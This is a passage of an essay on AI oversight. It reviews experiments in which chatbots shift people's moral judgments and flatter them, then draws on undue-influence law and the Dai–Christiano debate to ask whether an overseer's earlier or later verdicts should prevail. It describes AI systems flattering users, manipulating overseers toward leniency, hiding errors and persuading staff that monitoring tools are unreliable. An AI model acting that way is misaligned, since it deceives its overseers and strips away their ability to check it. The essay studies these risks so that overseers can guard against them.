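### Scientists who rated the same idea twice

Experts' standards can shift within a month. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas related to their own work, and to rate seven again a median of 23 days later. In each round, six ideas came from an AI system and one came from a recent paper by human scientists. The human idea was the same both times, though nobody had told the participants it would return. They gave each idea an overall score from 0 to 10 and rated it on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity.

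Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues used the first set of ratings to adjust how the system selected ideas. Participants rated the AI ideas 0.29 points higher in the second round, but they also rated the unchanged human idea 0.44 points higher. After the researchers subtracted each participant's change on the human idea, no improvement remained (a difference of −0.16 points, 95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45).

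The result suggests that standards drifted, but not that AI caused the drift. Everyone rated AI ideas in both rounds, so nobody knows how the scores would have changed without them. The average rise of 0.44 points is also uncertain, because its confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01. There is firmer evidence that individuals were inconsistent. Agreement between their two overall scores for the same idea was only 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. The importance they gave to each quality did not measurably change, so they may have kept the same priorities but used the scale differently, like patients who recalibrate after an illness.

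Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since weeks passed between the rounds and the idea's position in the questionnaire made no measurable difference. Participants may have got used to the rating form. The human idea, which scored well above the AI ideas in both rounds, may also have looked better once participants had seen more AI ideas. That would be an effect of AI, but detecting it would require a second group who rated only human ideas.

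### Chatbots that argue for a moral position

Experiments in which a chatbot takes sides give clearer evidence that AI can change people's moral judgments. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed the same dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from moral rules or for whatever produced the most well-being overall. Two weeks after that, participants judged the dilemmas alone again.

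Each group moved towards its chatbot's principles. Immediately after the discussions, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination to follow rules and by 0.98 in their inclination to weigh consequences. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, although the gap in rule-following had shrunk by about two fifths. They think participants had internalised the arguments. The dilemmas were the same each time, so participants might also have remembered some of their answers. New dilemmas would have better tested whether participants had adopted a principle.

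In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 participants to rate on a 9-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then tried to move the same people in both directions, arguing for leniency on acts they had rated above 5 and for strictness on acts they had rated below 5. Among those who returned about two weeks later, the average rating of acts it tried to excuse fell from 7.48 before the chat to 6.98 after it and 6.81 at the follow-up. For the 26 people with complete ratings of acts it tried to condemn, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. Ratings barely changed for acts that participants had discussed with a neutral chatbot.

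The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, which is a weakness because extreme ratings tend to become less extreme on a second attempt anyway, since chance contributed to the first. The neutral ratings averaged close to the middle, where such changes would largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but it would have been more convincing if they had also had the chatbot push some ratings away from the middle.

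Neither experiment shows whether people responded to the quality of the arguments. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested this by removing the arguments from some of the advice. The 1,269 participants read advice for or against pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others, then judged whether pushing him was right. When ChatGPT's advice included an argument, 70% of those advised to push him thought it was right, compared with 27% of those advised not to. Without an argument, the figures were 77% and 23%. The results were much the same when the advice was attributed to a "moral advisor".

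These people deferred to the advice rather than learning from the reasons given for it. However, the advice came from the December 2022 version of ChatGPT, and its arguments were a few sentences long. A current model might offer reasons that do affect people's judgments. The experiment also measured judgments only once, so it cannot show whether deference lasts as long as the changes Lyu and Teng found.

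### Suggestions that nobody asked for

People can also change their opinions without seeking advice. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that view.

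Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes later experiments with more than 2,500 people on subjects such as the death penalty. A biased assistant moved people's opinions towards its position by almost half a point on a 5-point scale, even among those who accepted none of its suggestions. About three quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and a warning that the AI could make mistakes did little to prevent this shift.

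Some of this change could be learning. One suggestion argued that the death penalty violates the US Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment, a real argument that a writer might not have considered. But people who hear only one side and think it balanced will give it too much weight. A fairer test of learning would give everyone the same arguments and vary only how they are presented.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,004 people viewed mock search results. AI summaries changed their attitudes more when they appeared at the top of the page than in the middle. A summary's position is no reason to believe its claims, although the difference may have arisen because more people read the summaries at the top.

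### Flattery

AI models often agree with users or praise them when they should not, which researchers call *sycophancy*. In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot endorsed their behaviour later rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a 7-point scale, than those whose chatbot did not. They were also about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person's perspective less often, which gave its users fewer relevant considerations to learn from. They still rated its answers as better.

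Cheng and colleagues compared the groups only after the conversation, so some of the difference could come from the other chatbot persuading people that they were at fault. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral chatbot as the comparison. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as thinking oneself right, but the result suggests that flattery alone may have a smaller effect than Cheng's figures imply.

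Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial in which 1,364 people had twelve conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had none. Participants generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale among those who used the flattering chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. The flattering chatbot's users were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. Their intellectual humility did not measurably change.

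The change over three weeks more likely came from participants comparing their friends with a chatbot that always seemed to understand than from their friends becoming worse company. If so, participants were affected both by flattery and by getting used to it. The effects were small, and nobody knows whether they would grow or fade over a year.

### A month of daily conversation

The clearest evidence of people getting used to an AI comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers altered the internal activity of one language model to make versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks.

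At first, people found the warm versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap was only 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. Helpfulness ratings stayed about level. Boredom with the questionnaire would probably have lowered all the ratings, so it does not explain this pattern well.

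Yet people who talked to the warm versions became *more* interested in having an AI companion. They also moved about 5 points further towards believing that AI systems are really conscious. They had no new evidence for this, since the researchers had only made the model behave as if it had feelings and a life of its own. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had a single conversation, warmth had no measurable effect on this belief a month later. The model's presentation therefore seems to have swayed people only through repeated conversations.

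Other changes look more like learning. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people chose whether to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other. After five minutes with an AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. About two thirds had chosen the AI at first, so much of this gap seems to come from people who changed their preference after talking to a stranger. They had found strangers less judgmental than they expected, which is a good reason to change one's mind.

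In a 28-day trial that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal. They may have learned that the chatbot was a good listener, but it is less clear what they could have learned from it about other people.

### Users who regretted what they did

Records of ordinary use show what people choose to discuss with AI when no trial sets the topic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They found signs that users had acted against their own values in roughly 270 conversations (0.018%). Typically, someone had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then returned to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted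 their own intuition.

Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user's value judgments had clearly been distorted. They warn that this is not evidence that there were none, because their method relied on users recognising the problem and saying so in the same conversation. Even with fuller data, such cases could be hard to find, because a user whose values have changed may, like Bob, see nothing to regret. In the same records, most users who had adopted false beliefs that Claude encouraged kept believing them. Regret is therefore a poor way to find lasting changes in values, though it can reveal that a system briefly led someone astray.

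### Telling the changes apart

Better designs could separate the four kinds of change by varying one thing at a time.

| Kind of change | What researchers could vary | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from good reasons | Strong arguments, weak arguments or none for the same verdict | Only strong arguments change judgments, and the change extends to new cases |
| Getting used to something | The number of encounters, without any argument | The change grows with repetition and fades after a long break |
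| Framing or flattery | Tone, praise or position, with the same content | Judgments follow the presentation |
| Fatigue | Whether the same case comes early, late or after a rest | Judgments return to normal after the rest |

Tasks with known answers also help, because researchers can check whether people have moved towards the truth. Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked people whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, then showed them a biased AI's answer. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, people changed their answer on about a third of trials, and working with the AI increased their own bias.

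In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to an overseer's work. Participants judged long answers from an AI model that they knew was usually, but not always, right. After researching the questions online, they became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. An overseer in this position would sincerely report that she had checked the evidence, even though checking had not helped her notice the errors. In another experiment, with 192 people, reading arguments for both possible answers improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall.

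Those 192 people came from an online recruitment site. Few studies seem to follow professional overseers over months of work. Their judgments may change differently because they have training, colleagues and far more practice. Researchers could ask new overseers to judge a fixed set of cases before they start, then randomly assign some to begin months later than others. Mixing the old cases unannounced into both groups' later work would show how far judgments drift without daily exposure to AI. If some cases had known outcomes, such as an unapproved action that later deleted a customer's files, researchers could also check whether experienced overseers had become better at spotting danger or just quicker to approve.

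## Should an AI overseer's earlier judgments outrank later ones?

Organisations that employ overseers cannot wait for such trials before deciding whose verdict to follow. Suppose an overseer, Lena, judges on her first day that an AI system must not finish long tasks without asking permission, and a year later she approves of it doing so. Her colleague Omar changes his mind in the same way. Lena has read the full logs of 300 long tasks and can say which kinds tend to go wrong. Omar has mostly read the system's own confident summaries, and he stopped opening the logs months ago. Both sincerely say that experience has taught them better, so their employer cannot learn whose change of mind is well informed just by asking them.

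### What carries over from the dementia debate

Dworkin and his critics wrote about patients and did not apply their arguments to overseers, so doing that here is an inference. Dworkin gives a past decision authority only if the person never changed their mind while competent. Lena and Omar are competent and have changed their minds, much like the lucid Jehovah's Witness, who gets his transfusion even if he asks for it out of weakness. On this reasoning, their later verdicts replace their earlier ones, even in Omar's case, because trusting a system too much does not make someone incompetent.

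But Dworkin was defending people's right to run their own lives. The Witness may give in to weakness because the life at stake is his. Omar has no similar right to let a system work unsupervised on customers' files because he is tired of checking it, and Lena has no right to make her employer enforce her first verdict. Overseers have authority because their employer wants correct verdicts. The employer can follow the earlier verdict, the later one, or neither without taking control of anyone's life.

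Each verdict therefore counts mainly as evidence of whether the behaviour is acceptable. Dworkin objects to the evidentiary view that people may knowingly choose against their own interests, but this objection doesn't apply to an overseer, whose job is to get the answer right for other people. A later verdict usually draws on more experience, which is a good reason to prefer it unless that experience consisted mostly of reading flattering reports.

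Franklin-Hall's argument in the dementia debate, that people revise a value only if they can understand what they are giving up, is still useful here. Overseers still have this ability, but they may not have used it. Lena can explain why she objected on her first day and what has since answered the objection. If Omar remembers only that he used to be "overcautious", he has dropped his objection without answering it. Asking overseers to explain why they changed their minds can fail as a test, because a persuasive system might give Omar a plausible answer that he repeats as his own.

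It also matters whether the overseer agreed beforehand to be held to the first verdict. If Lena signed such an agreement, her case is closer to Ulysses's than that of a colleague who did not. She foresaw that her judgment might soften, so her colleagues would not be treating her unfairly by resisting the change. Hobbes's objection that people can release themselves from their own promises does not apply, because she made this promise to her colleagues. But her agreement cannot make the first verdict right for customers, who never agreed to it. Unlike Ulysses, she also had to guess how the experience would change her.

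### Undue influence

Omar's situation differs from the dementia cases because the system he is judging may have changed his mind. An AI system, or the company that sells it, may gain a great deal when an overseer becomes more lenient, whereas Alzheimer's disease gains nothing when a patient comes to enjoy her life. The law of wills and contracts has long dealt with people who benefit from a decision they helped to shape.

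Courts of equity developed the doctrine of *undue influence* to protect people who enter transactions because of someone else's improper influence, as the law firm Reynolds Porter Chamberlain's *For richer for poorer until debt do us part* explains. Sometimes the person can prove the influence, and in other cases the court presumes it. The leading English decision on this presumption is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001). Mitchell's *First thoughts on RBS v Etridge* (2001) says that the claimant must show a relationship of trust and confidence, and a transaction that calls for explanation. The other side then has to disprove undue influence. For example, an elderly man can give £20 at Christmas to a nurse he relies on without anyone needing an explanation, but if he gives her his house, she may have to show that he decided freely.

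Most of the *Etridge* appeals concerned wives who had offered their homes as security for their husbands' debts. The banks had not pressured anyone. But Ho (2002) explains in *Undue Influence* that a wife could still escape the arrangement if the bank had *constructive notice* of her husband's undue influence, meaning that the circumstances should have put the bank on guard. A bank could protect itself by making sure she received independent legal advice. The adviser had to explain the risks and leave the decision to her.

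American law sets similar conditions for the presumption but limits its effect. The Restatement of Property, a summary of the law quoted in Mondaq's *Issues in trust estate litigation*, requires a confidential relationship and suspicious circumstances surrounding the gift or will. The person defending the gift must then produce some evidence that it was genuine. If they do, the challenger still has to persuade the court.

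Some courts are more reluctant to presume undue influence over a will than over a gift made during life. All About Estates' *Who holds the burden of proof when undue influence is claimed?* describes a Canadian case in which the court held that motive and opportunity were not enough to overturn a will. The challenger had to prove that somebody actually exercised overbearing power. English law also leaves the burden with the challenger, but in 2025 the Law Commission's *Recommendations to modernise wills law to promote testamentary freedom* proposed letting courts infer undue influence from evidence that gave reasonable grounds to suspect it. Whoever wanted to enforce the will would then have to satisfy the court that no such influence had occurred, as Macfarlanes' *Modernising wills* explains. The government welcomed the report but wanted to ensure that reform would not compromise existing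 freedoms.

That concern makes sense for wills, because people should be free to leave their property to an unpopular friend. Overseers do not need the same protection, since their verdicts do not give away their own property, so the rule for lifetime gifts is a better model. An overseer who depends on a system's reports to know what it did is in a relationship of trust with it, at least in the relevant sense. A reversal that lets the system act with less supervision calls for explanation. Lena can explain her reversal with evidence from the logs, but Omar can cite only the system's summaries, which are no better evidence than the nurse's own word that the old man wanted her to have the house.

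Omar may be right, but the presumption requires somebody to produce evidence that did not come from the system. If nobody does, his first verdict should stay in force for now. Similarly, when a court strikes down a will, an earlier valid one usually takes effect because nothing valid has replaced it, whether or not the court thinks the earlier will was wiser.

The company that built the system is in roughly the bank's position. It may not want to mislead Omar, but it benefits from his approval and knows how much he relies on the system for information. It should arrange for an independent person to review the case. Unlike the wife's solicitor, this reviewer could have the power to overrule Omar, because the decision mainly affects other people.

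Legal cases usually involve a person who exploited someone's trust, but an AI system might influence an overseer without anyone having planned it. *The self-unalignment problem*, an essay based mainly on Jan Kulveit's ideas, describes people as having parts that want different things and a process that turns those wants into decisions. A system that learns how this process works may be able to gain approval by changing it. In the essay's example, someone asks an assistant to help them be more productive at work, and the assistant could succeed by making them care less about friends, family and sport. Similarly, Omar wants both speed and safety. A system rewarded in training for his approval might be able to get it just by asking when he is busy, without persuading him that safety is unimportant.

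Spivack (2010), in *Why the Testamentary Doctrine of Undue Influence Should Be Abolished*, argues that the doctrine, as courts apply it to wills, is unclear, unfair and unpredictable. An employer could create the same problems by calling a change of mind "suspicious" whenever managers disliked it. To prevent that, the employer should say in advance which changes need an explanation, such as any reversal that removes a check on what a system does.

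### A researcher whose earlier self would be suspicious

*Is there a natural abstraction of good?*, a public dialogue from early 2026 between Alfour and an AI safety researcher known as davidad, contains a real example of this kind of change. Davidad says that recent language models seem to have grasped what it means to be good, beyond merely copying human values. He thinks this makes it much easier than he had believed to build AI systems that behave well. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a dialogue with Vals, he says he now thinks it unlikely that much more capable descendants of these models would kill everyone.

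He says he regained confidence in this view over the previous year by talking to language models about it, and that his 2024 self should find this very suspicious. In late 2024 he publicly discouraged people from exploring models this way. He still thinks some people should refuse to engage with them "as a hedge against the possibility of memetic compromise", by which he means ideas that spread by damaging people's judgment.

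Following davidad's earlier judgment would not be simple, because he has had more than one. From 1999 to 2012 he thought a machine better than humans at every kind of thinking would also be better at morality. From 2016 to 2023 he thought a machine could easily have strategic skill without moral ability. He formed the first view long before modern language models existed, and it is closer to his present view than the second is. Anyone who wants to hold him to a judgment he formed before exposure to these models must say which one and why.

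davidad's dialogue partner, Gabriel Alfour, says that he and others had expected the conversations to have this effect. If so, the change is weaker evidence that davidad learned something, just as a change in a morning forecast is suspect if a critic could have predicted its direction the night before. Alfour would be more impressed by someone who put models in many realistic moral situations and classified how they acted. davidad answers that existing benchmarks do not capture what he has noticed, and that people with more than 1,000 hours of experience can judge a new model well in about two hours.

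That may be true, since experts often notice things before anyone can measure them. But his explanation relies heavily on conversations with the kind of system he is judging, and people without that experience cannot check it. They should wait for other evidence before relaxing any safeguards because of his change of mind. He partly agrees, because he wants some people, particularly very moral and mentally healthy ones, to stay uninfluenced by language models so they can help decide which ideas of goodness to approve.

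### Dai and Christiano on persuasion

In 2021, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano debated online whether people could keep control of their values while surrounded by persuasive AI. Dai fears that people may come under the "undue influence" of AI advisers that are extremely convincing but poor at philosophy, and so lose the ability to reason their way to better values. He also fears that people may try to prevent this by asking AI systems to preserve their current values, which would preserve their mistakes too if they cannot tell drift from philosophical progress. An employer who accepts Omar's new verdict without question risks the first failure, and one who holds Lena to her first verdict forever risks the second.

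Christiano considers an AI system that tries to determine what a person would conclude after ideal deliberation. Call that conclusion X. The system cannot observe X, but it can observe X′, the judgment the person states after thinking and talking in the ordinary way. It treats X′ only as evidence of X and uses it to form a best estimate, which Christiano calls X″. A manipulator could send the person a message designed to distort X′.

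If the system knows everything the manipulator knows, including that Omar read the message, the manipulator cannot expect to push X″ in a chosen direction. If the message was meant to make Omar approve, the system would discount his approval, as in the example of the doctor and the drug company. The manipulator can still make Omar's judgment less informative.

This depends on the system being able to recognise the influence. Christiano expects it often could, because spotting a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. If a manipulator generates many messages and sends the one most likely to work, an equally capable defender can predict its effect too. The defender could then block the message or warn the person about the likely error. Christiano admits that reality is more complicated than his model. Among other things, nobody has a definition of ideal deliberation,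 and he does not want AI systems to treat people's instructions merely as evidence.

Christiano's defender is on the person's side, but an overseer cannot assume the same of the system she is judging. If that system estimated what Omar would think on reflection, it could dismiss his objections as passing moods and treat his approvals as considered judgments. Another person or an independent system should therefore decide which of his judgments to discount. Christiano does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from applying his model to a case where the system making the estimate may also be the manipulator.

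Dai replies that the most worrying attack would look like a normal conversation about ethics. An AI would choose each remark to lead the listener to a particular conclusion, although a sincere person might have made any of the same remarks. The argument might contain an error that neither the listener nor the listener's AI could detect. People can check a claim about a bridge or a drug, but nobody knows in general which kinds of philosophical reasoning lead to the truth.

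Armstrong (2017) points out in *New circumstances, new values?* that most people see nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone they disagree with, and most think it wrong to brainwash people into obedience. A sufficiently capable AI might be able to brainwash someone through such a conversation. The experiments on chatbots and moral judgment found much smaller changes, but Armstrong's point applies to them as well. Lena and Omar agreed to talk to the system every day, but they did not agree to whatever those conversations would do to their standards. A rule that forbids only lies and threats would not protect them.

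Christiano answers that a manipulator of this kind would have to keep choosing remarks that push the same way, and a defender could notice the pattern. But he acknowledges that good arguments for a correct conclusion also push repeatedly in one direction. The defender doesn't see the alternatives the manipulator discarded, so it cannot easily tell a suspicious run of arguments from a sound one. He thinks this matters only if the right answer depends on things that other people know and the person and their AI do not, or if the AI has to defer to a discussion that includes other people. Many of an overseer's decisions are like this, because she has to learn from customers and colleagues what they would accept.

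Unlike Christiano's defender, an employer can run the same AI system many times on the same question and see what else it might have told Omar. If most of the other reports mention a risk that his left out, he probably received an unusually favourable selection. Comparing reports would not help if every version left out the same risk, but it would reveal some influence that no single conversation could.

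Dai also considers a filter that learns what an uncompromised person would naturally say and flags anything unusual. If Dai honestly changed his mind in a way the filter did not predict, his own AI might warn him that telling Christiano would lead Christiano's AI to flag Dai as possibly manipulated. People would learn to keep surprising ideas to themselves, and moral progress would depend more on what filters predicted than on what people thought. Christiano replies that he would rather examine the effects of what someone says than guess whether the speaker has been compromised. Similarly, an employer should treat Lena's reversal as a reason to examine her evidence and should not punish her for changing her mind.

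In another exchange, the two guessed how much of the future's potential value people will lose by deliberating badly. Dai thought the loss could easily exceed half. Christiano guessed 10% from errors that the wisest living people could avoid and another 10% from errors that are harder to avoid. Neither had data, and their guesses were about humanity's long-term choices rather than workplace verdicts. Though Christiano was more optimistic, he thought the main source of the first 10% was the ability to lock in a poor view, so he was inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI might help people make.

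### Asking an idealised self

If neither Lena on her first day nor Lena a year later is fully reliable, one could appeal to an idealised Lena who knows all the relevant facts and has had unlimited time to think. Christiano's X is a judgment of this kind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that such a self could settle what a person should value, because a person may have many idealised selves who disagree.

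The order in which someone reads books or meets friends can change the convictions they end up with, even if they eventually read the same books and meet the same friends. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists without containing any false statements or errors of logic. An altruist who has not read it may call its effect brainwashing, but would call it an insight afterwards. If the process for idealising the altruist's values includes the novel, the idealised self is an egoist, and if not, it remains an altruist. Neither self can settle whether to include the novel without begging the question.

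Asking the idealised self to approve of the process does not help either, because a brainwashed person could approve of the brainwashing, as Bob approved of being shown conspiracy theories. For the same reason, Omar's satisfaction with how he came to trust the system is weak evidence.

Carlsmith considers a more promising test, which is whether the persuasion would have worked regardless of its content. If a speaker could have convinced Omar of anything, Omar's agreement is little evidence about the view he adopted. But people also become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and few would call that brainwashing. Some manipulative messages may also work only because of their content, as the novel does. The test identifies some bad influences, but it misses others and also flags some ordinary ones.

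Carlsmith discusses another way to distinguish teaching from manipulation in an essay on C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*. Lewis compared good teachers to old birds teaching young ones to fly, because they pass on standards they accept themselves. He compared manipulators to poultry-keepers, who shape their birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. Lewis thought this difference depended on an objective morality, and Carlsmith finds his argument often careless, but the comparison suggests a check that does not depend on that theory. If a system tells Omar that frequent permission requests waste time, someone can ask it about a rival product that makes fewer requests. If it then calls the requests an essential safeguard, it was not applying the same standard to both products. A consistent answer would be mildly reassuring, though the system could be wrong about both.

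The disagreement among idealised selves matters less for some verdicts than for others. Whether a command will delete a customer's files does not depend on anyone's values. Carlsmith accepts that idealised selves may agree about a lot, even if they never agree about everything. Almost any well-informed version of Lena would object to a system that hid its mistakes from her, but these versions might disagree about how much privacy to give up for faster service. An employer cannot answer questions like that by imagining an ideal Lena. Someone has to choose, and the people whose privacy is at stake have a better claim to be consulted than Lena's earlier or later self.

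### Four strengths of authority

An employer can give a first verdict more or less power over a later one. The first verdict could be a *veto* that the overseer can never lift, or a *default* that she can revoke by a set procedure. A conflict between the two verdicts could be a *trigger* that sends the case to other people. Or the first verdict could be *evidence only*, which someone weighs along with everything else. The table shows how each would probably work for Lena and Omar.

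| Power of the first verdict | Lena, who learned | Omar, who was swayed |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Her better judgment never takes effect | Blocks his mistake |
| Default she or he can revoke | Takes effect after a delay | Blocks his mistake if the procedure tests more than sincerity |
| Trigger for review | Takes effect if reviewers accept her evidence | Probably blocks his mistake if reviewers examine the logs themselves |
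| Evidence only | Takes effect soon, if someone recognises her experience | His mistake may well get through |

A veto for earlier verdicts would protect the employer from Omar only by preventing Lena from using her experience. It would also repeat the fault of the assistants that lock people into their initial values. Worse, the earlier verdict might be the more lenient one. If Lena let a system send emails without showing her the drafts, then discovered that it was hiding errors, a veto would stop her from withdrawing the permission. If earlier verdicts have any special authority, it should therefore apply only to changes that loosen control over a system, and new objections should take effect at once.

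A change in an overseer's judgment can look strict and still loosen control over an AI system. For example, a system might persuade Omar that a monitoring tool is unreliable, which would leave the system with less supervision. Employers should judge such a change by what it would free the system to do, rather than by how harsh the new verdict sounds.

Some limits, such as a ban on systems switching off their own monitoring, may deserve something close to a veto. But an employer who wants a limit like that should adopt it openly as a rule, after consulting more people, and provide a way to amend it, because one employee's opinion on her first day is a poor basis for a permanent rule.

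Treating the earlier judgment as a default is fairer to Lena. Before her approval took effect, she might have to write down her old objection in terms she would have accepted at the time, and explain what answers it. She could then judge some new cases from the raw logs, without the system's summaries, including some where the employer already knows that something went wrong. Lena would probably do well, but Omar might approve several of the tasks that ended badly and discover that he had been relying on the summaries. If the test left out cases with known outcomes, it might only make him more confident.

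This procedure detects mistakes about facts better than changes in values. Suppose Omar can read the logs well but no longer minds when a system reads private messages to finish a task sooner. No later accident will prove him right or wrong. He can describe his old objection accurately and sincerely say that convenience matters more. He would pass the test whether he had thought carefully about privacy or had merely got used to losing it.

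Review by other people is more useful here. If people who have not worked with the system hear Omar's reasons and still object, that is a good reason not to impose his new view on customers, though it does not prove him wrong. The reviewers should include someone with little exposure to AI, as davidad recommends. They should also include someone with long experience of a different system, because inexperienced reviewers may repeat the mistake Lena made on her first day. Each reviewer should judge the raw case before reading Omar's argument. Otherwise, a persuasive argument that began with the system could spread through Omar to every reviewer.

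Reviews take time, and an overseer may give hundreds of verdicts a week. Treating the first verdict only as evidence saves that time. In theory it is also the most accurate approach, since both verdicts are evidence and neither overseer has a right to the last word. If somebody knew how likely Omar was to have been swayed, they could discount his approval by the right amount and accept most of Lena's. In practice nobody knows this, and the person weighing the verdicts is often the overseer whose judgment is in doubt. If developers train a system only on the latest verdicts, nobody weighs those verdicts against the earlier ones.

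The best choice therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. When the employer can easily undo a decision, such as whether a system may reorganise a draft report, it is enough to treat the first verdict only as evidence and check occasionally. A change of verdict that reduces supervision should normally trigger a review. If the harm could be serious or permanent, the first verdict should also remain the default until the overseer has completed the procedure and the reviewers agree. Lena would then sometimes have to wait a few weeks before a permission she was right to give took effect.

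New overseers could help design these checks before they have any experience of the system. P, the electrician with bipolar disorder, listed the signs that should prompt doctors to assess him. On his first day, Omar could likewise have asked his colleagues to review his approvals if he ever stopped opening the logs.
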